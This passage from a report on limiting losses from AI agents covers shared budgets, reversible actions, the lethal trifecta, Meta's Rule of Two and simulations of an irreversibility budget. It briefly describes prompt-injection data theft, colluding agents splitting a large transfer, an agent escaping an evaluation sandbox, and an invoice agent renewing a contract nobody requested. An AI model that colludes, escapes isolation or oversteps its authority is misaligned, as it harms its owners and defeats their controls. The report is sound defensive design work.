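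The chain could add a shared limit of $20,000 a day. Cutting each agent's daily limit to $200 would give the same total, but then no agent could make more than four full refunds, even on a day when the others were idle. If the agents together normally refund $12,000 a day, the shared limit leaves room for busy days at particular shops. However, an attacker could use up the shared limit by mid-morning, and honest customers would have to wait until the next day for their refunds.

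### Undoing actions and delaying them

An owner can also reduce the possible loss by making actions reversible. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early system for running actions that a language model generates. They proposed that people check the results afterwards instead of approving each action beforehand, but conceded that for something like an audit report it may be better to check the process.

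Checking an agent's actions afterwards is safe only if the user can undo a bad action or tolerate its effects. Patil and colleagues call the second condition "damage confinement" and treat it as a measure of how much risk the user is willing to accept. A user might accept an agent occasionally sending a pizza to the wrong address, but not let it deal with their bank.

GoEX has two ways to reverse a change to a database. It can hold the change open until the user confirms or cancels it. This guarantees a clean reversal but slows the database, and other users may have to wait. Alternatively, the model writes a second operation meant to reverse the first, and GoEX tests both on a small artificial database. This lets other users keep working, but the reversal may fail on the real data. For files, GoEX can keep earlier versions, and it could make deleted emails recoverable by copying them first.

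Isolated environments reduce losses in a similar way. If an agent ruins a copy of a project, the owner loses only the work done on that copy. The greater risk comes when somebody applies the changes to the original. Patil and colleagues note that isolation is a poor fit for tasks whose purpose is to change the user's system.

The shop could delay commitment by holding every refund until the evening. This would help only if staff or a program looked for suspicious refunds in the meantime.

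How much an owner can recover depends on the type of action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by how hard they are to undo when a new requirement arrives partway through a task. The shop examples are this report's own illustrations.

| Class of action | Cost of undoing it | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | None | Reading the refund policy |
| Has an exact reverse | Usually small | Labelling a complaint as urgent |
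| Allows only compensation | Always something | Paying a refund, then asking for the money back |
| Allows neither | Nobody can undo it | Telling a stranger a customer's address |

No planning method can avoid these consequences once the agent has acted. *Revisable by Design* concludes that the only way to reduce them is to change the tools, for instance by making actions reversible by default or postponing the irreversible steps.

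Reversibility also protects against ordinary misunderstandings. Li and colleagues describe agents that turn a vague request into an irreversible series of actions, such as deleting the wrong files, with no attacker involved. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. ASIS International quotes the agencies' advice to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains until standards mature.

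### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some losses require a combination of abilities, each of which may be acceptable alone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison cites the GitHub attack on private repositories, which combined all three. If an agent lacks any one of them, an attacker can't steal data this way.

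The outgoing channel is easy to overlook because a web request, an image loaded from another site, or a link for the user to click can each carry stolen data. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. With 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of getting past such a product at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which elastic least privilege uses as part of its ceiling, turns the warning into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

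- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes making changes, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes files without leaking any.

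Meta's example is an agent that manages email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. They could run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or they could let it send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft, which limits C. Each choice blocks the same attack but makes the agent less useful in a different way.

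Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Elastic least privilege is stricter here, because its labels stay with the session after the agent gives up a right.

The rule forbids a combination of properties instead of requiring an estimate of loss. This makes it easy to check but sometimes too strict or too lenient. The refund agent has all three properties because it reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and sends them money. Taken literally, the rule requires supervision even though the agent can refund at most $2,000 a day. A coding agent that reads only trusted material can have properties B and C without supervision, but it might still delete a production database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against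 an agent's own errors.

### The Irreversibility Budget

The shared refund limit counts every refunded dollar as lost, even if the chain could get some of the money back. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes counting, for each action, only the loss likely to remain after any cancellation, compensation or other recovery. This amount is set at a confidence level. At 95%, for example, the actual loss should exceed it in no more than one case in 20.

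Before an action takes effect, software outside the agent calculates its charge c and checks three budgets: the agent's, that of the workflow it belongs to, and that of the organisation that owns them. It refuses the action if, at any level,

reserved charges + committed charges + c > B.

Otherwise it reserves c at all three levels. It commits the charge when the action goes through and releases it if the agent cancels. A trusted registry, not the agent, identifies the type of action that determines the charge. The registry relies on evidence such as the tool and the form of the request, so a hijacked agent can't label a final transfer as refundable. If the registry can't identify the type, it applies the matching type with the highest charge.

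Unlike access control, the budget can block an action that the agent has permission to take. It also differs from elastic least privilege, which assigns a cost to the rights an agent holds. Parkinson and colleagues say that this cost isn't an estimate of loss.

Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. When a supplier's price rose sharply, all the agents had a reason to buy at the same time. On average, the company could recover 75% of an order's value, but each order counted against the shared budget at 52% of its value to allow for bad cases. The table shows the average loss, as a multiple of the company's tolerance, for agents with only individual limits and for agents that also shared a budget.

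| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the loss was excessive in all 300 runs under individual limits and in none under the shared budget. The figure of 48 is less striking given that the tolerance stayed at $250,000 as the number of agents grew, while the loss per agent was almost the same at 50, 200 and 1,000 agents. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would presumably tolerate a larger loss. The result still shows that individual limits don't bound the total unless somebody adds them up.

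The 0.48 also follows from the prices. A full budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders at 52 cents per dollar ordered. The company loses an average of 25 cents per dollar ordered, or about $120,000 in total, which is 0.48 of the budget.

Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. The loss was 1.03 times the tolerance with instant observation, but 2.2 times with a delay as long as the burst of buying. A budget that reserves the charge before each action doesn't depend on noticing losses quickly. Such a budget, shared across the agents, also limited the loss when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments. It let through only $459,000, while individual limits let through the full amount.

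This safety meant that less work got done. The budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price rise but only 14% of those in the burst. Once the agents had used up the budget, later routine purchases also had to wait for the next period. Allowing a limited number of approved exceptions restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of exposure. Doubling the budget instead led to an excessive loss in up to 33% of runs.

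### When the price is wrong

All these results depend on correct charges. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, although nothing looked wrong in the accounts. Setting them four times too high was safe, but the agents could then carry out only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. An overcharge is easier to correct, because people soon notice that their agents can do very little.

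Losses are harder to bound when one event makes several of them worse at once. In another test, the price rise also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The loss exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, because the charges assumed that each order's recovery was independent of the others. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the event almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst, the loss still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and doubling that delay was no better than not detecting the event at all.

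Events that affect many agents in the same way may be common. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same type of external action. The types appear to be broad, such as paying or sending, so this doesn't show that 84% did the same harm. It is still a good reason not to treat the risks from 100 refund agents as independent.

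A charge set at a confidence level can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. At 95% confidence its charge is zero, because it causes no loss in 96% of cases. Two independent actions like this have a 7.8% chance of at least one such loss, but the charge for each is still zero. Mohammadi mentions expected shortfall, which at the same confidence level averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases. Under that measure, the charge for each action would be $800,000.

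The guarantee is therefore narrower than the constraint L(d) ≤ B. If the accounting works, total charges can't exceed the budget, but the actual loss stays within it only if the charges are also high enough.

### Disclosure, persuasion and escape

Financial losses are the easiest to limit because people can count money and sometimes recover it, while harm from disclosure is much harder to limit. The refund agent may be able to look up every customer's address, and the $2,000 limit doesn't cover the harm from revealing them. OpenAI's guide describes a similar agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply before it is sent, the agent has still read sensitive records and could disclose them in other ways.

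The chain could limit each agent to 40 customer records a day. This would bound the number of records but not the harm, since a single record might contain the address of somebody hiding from a violent partner. The classes in *Revisable by Design* don't help, because looking up an address changes nothing and so leaves nothing to undo. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that have no common scale, such as money, exposed data and damaged reputation, but didn't test them. An owner who uses separate budgets doesn't have to convert privacy into dollars but still has to decide how much disclosure is acceptable. For many records no disclosure is acceptable, so the owner would have to deny access or close every route by which the data could leave.

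Losses through other people are also hard to bound, because an agent's authority includes whatever it can persuade them to do. If the refund agent can write to a supervisor who may approve refunds of $10,000, its $50 limit no longer caps the possible loss. The chain can cap the supervisor's refunds too, but it can't cap what a customer loses from a bank account after giving the agent a password, and that loss would not count against any budget.

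Finally, the limit holds only if the isolation holds. A worst-case loss of $2,000 assumes that the agent can reach the payment system only through the refund tool. If the agent could reach it another way, and the account held $5 million, the worst case would be $5 million, even if such an escape were unlikely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

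Some of the software that people rely on for isolation was never meant to guarantee it. OpenAI's guide warns that a harness doesn't by itself isolate an agent. OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by the security company Sophos, describes its optional sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". Stopping an escaped agent may not end the loss, because a token it has already passed to another service can remain valid.

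### Choosing among sufficient sets

Meta presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it. One reason is that an action can cost little and still exceed the agent's authority. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

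A limit also protects only the people whose losses the owner counts. If the refund agent read an employee's medical file and told nobody, the shop might lose nothing. The employee could still reasonably object that the agent didn't need to see it.

Bounding consequences comes closest to replacing least privilege when everything the agent can reach is disposable. An owner could give an agent full administrator rights on a temporary machine that holds only public code and has no network connection, without asking which of those rights it needs. The owner still withholds every right outside that machine. GoEX also relied on permissions for actions it couldn't reverse. A user could let the assistant read email but not send it, and the system chose which credentials to supply by looking for a service's name in the user's request. Patil and colleagues left open how to find the minimal permissions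 for a task.

Least privilege can also improve a design that already satisfies the loss limit. Removing a right can't increase the worst-case loss, because the agent can then do fewer things. If the agent doesn't need that right, removing it doesn't make the agent less useful. An owner can therefore start with any design within the limit and remove rights as long as the agent stays equally useful.

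In return, worst-case loss provides the ordering that least privilege lacks when a job has several minimal sets. The owner can combine the two problems:

minimise L(S), subject to S being sufficient for the job.

Suppose the agent could pay refunds with either the limited refund tool or a general right to make bank transfers. Each is a minimal set of privileges, but the agent could lose up to $2,000 a day with the first and the whole account balance with the second.

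This ordering accounts for combinations of rights, which adding up weights can miss. The three abilities in the lethal trifecta can cause a greater loss together than the sum of what each could cause alone. Two refund tools that share one $2,000 limit can lose at most $2,000 in total, even though each could lose that much alone. The owner therefore has to assess whole sets of rights, which is more work than assessing each right once.

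The combined problem also again requires knowing which sets of privileges are sufficient. For a request like "run my inbox", where nobody can list those sets in advance, the user would have to rely mainly on limits. The agent might be allowed to spend at most $100 a day, and be required to keep deleted messages for a month and hold each reply for an hour before sending it. Most of its mistakes would then cost little or be reversible, even if it had broad rights. But the delay wouldn't protect a confidential document included in a reply if the user didn't check the reply before it was sent, so the user would still have to decide which folders the agent needs to read.
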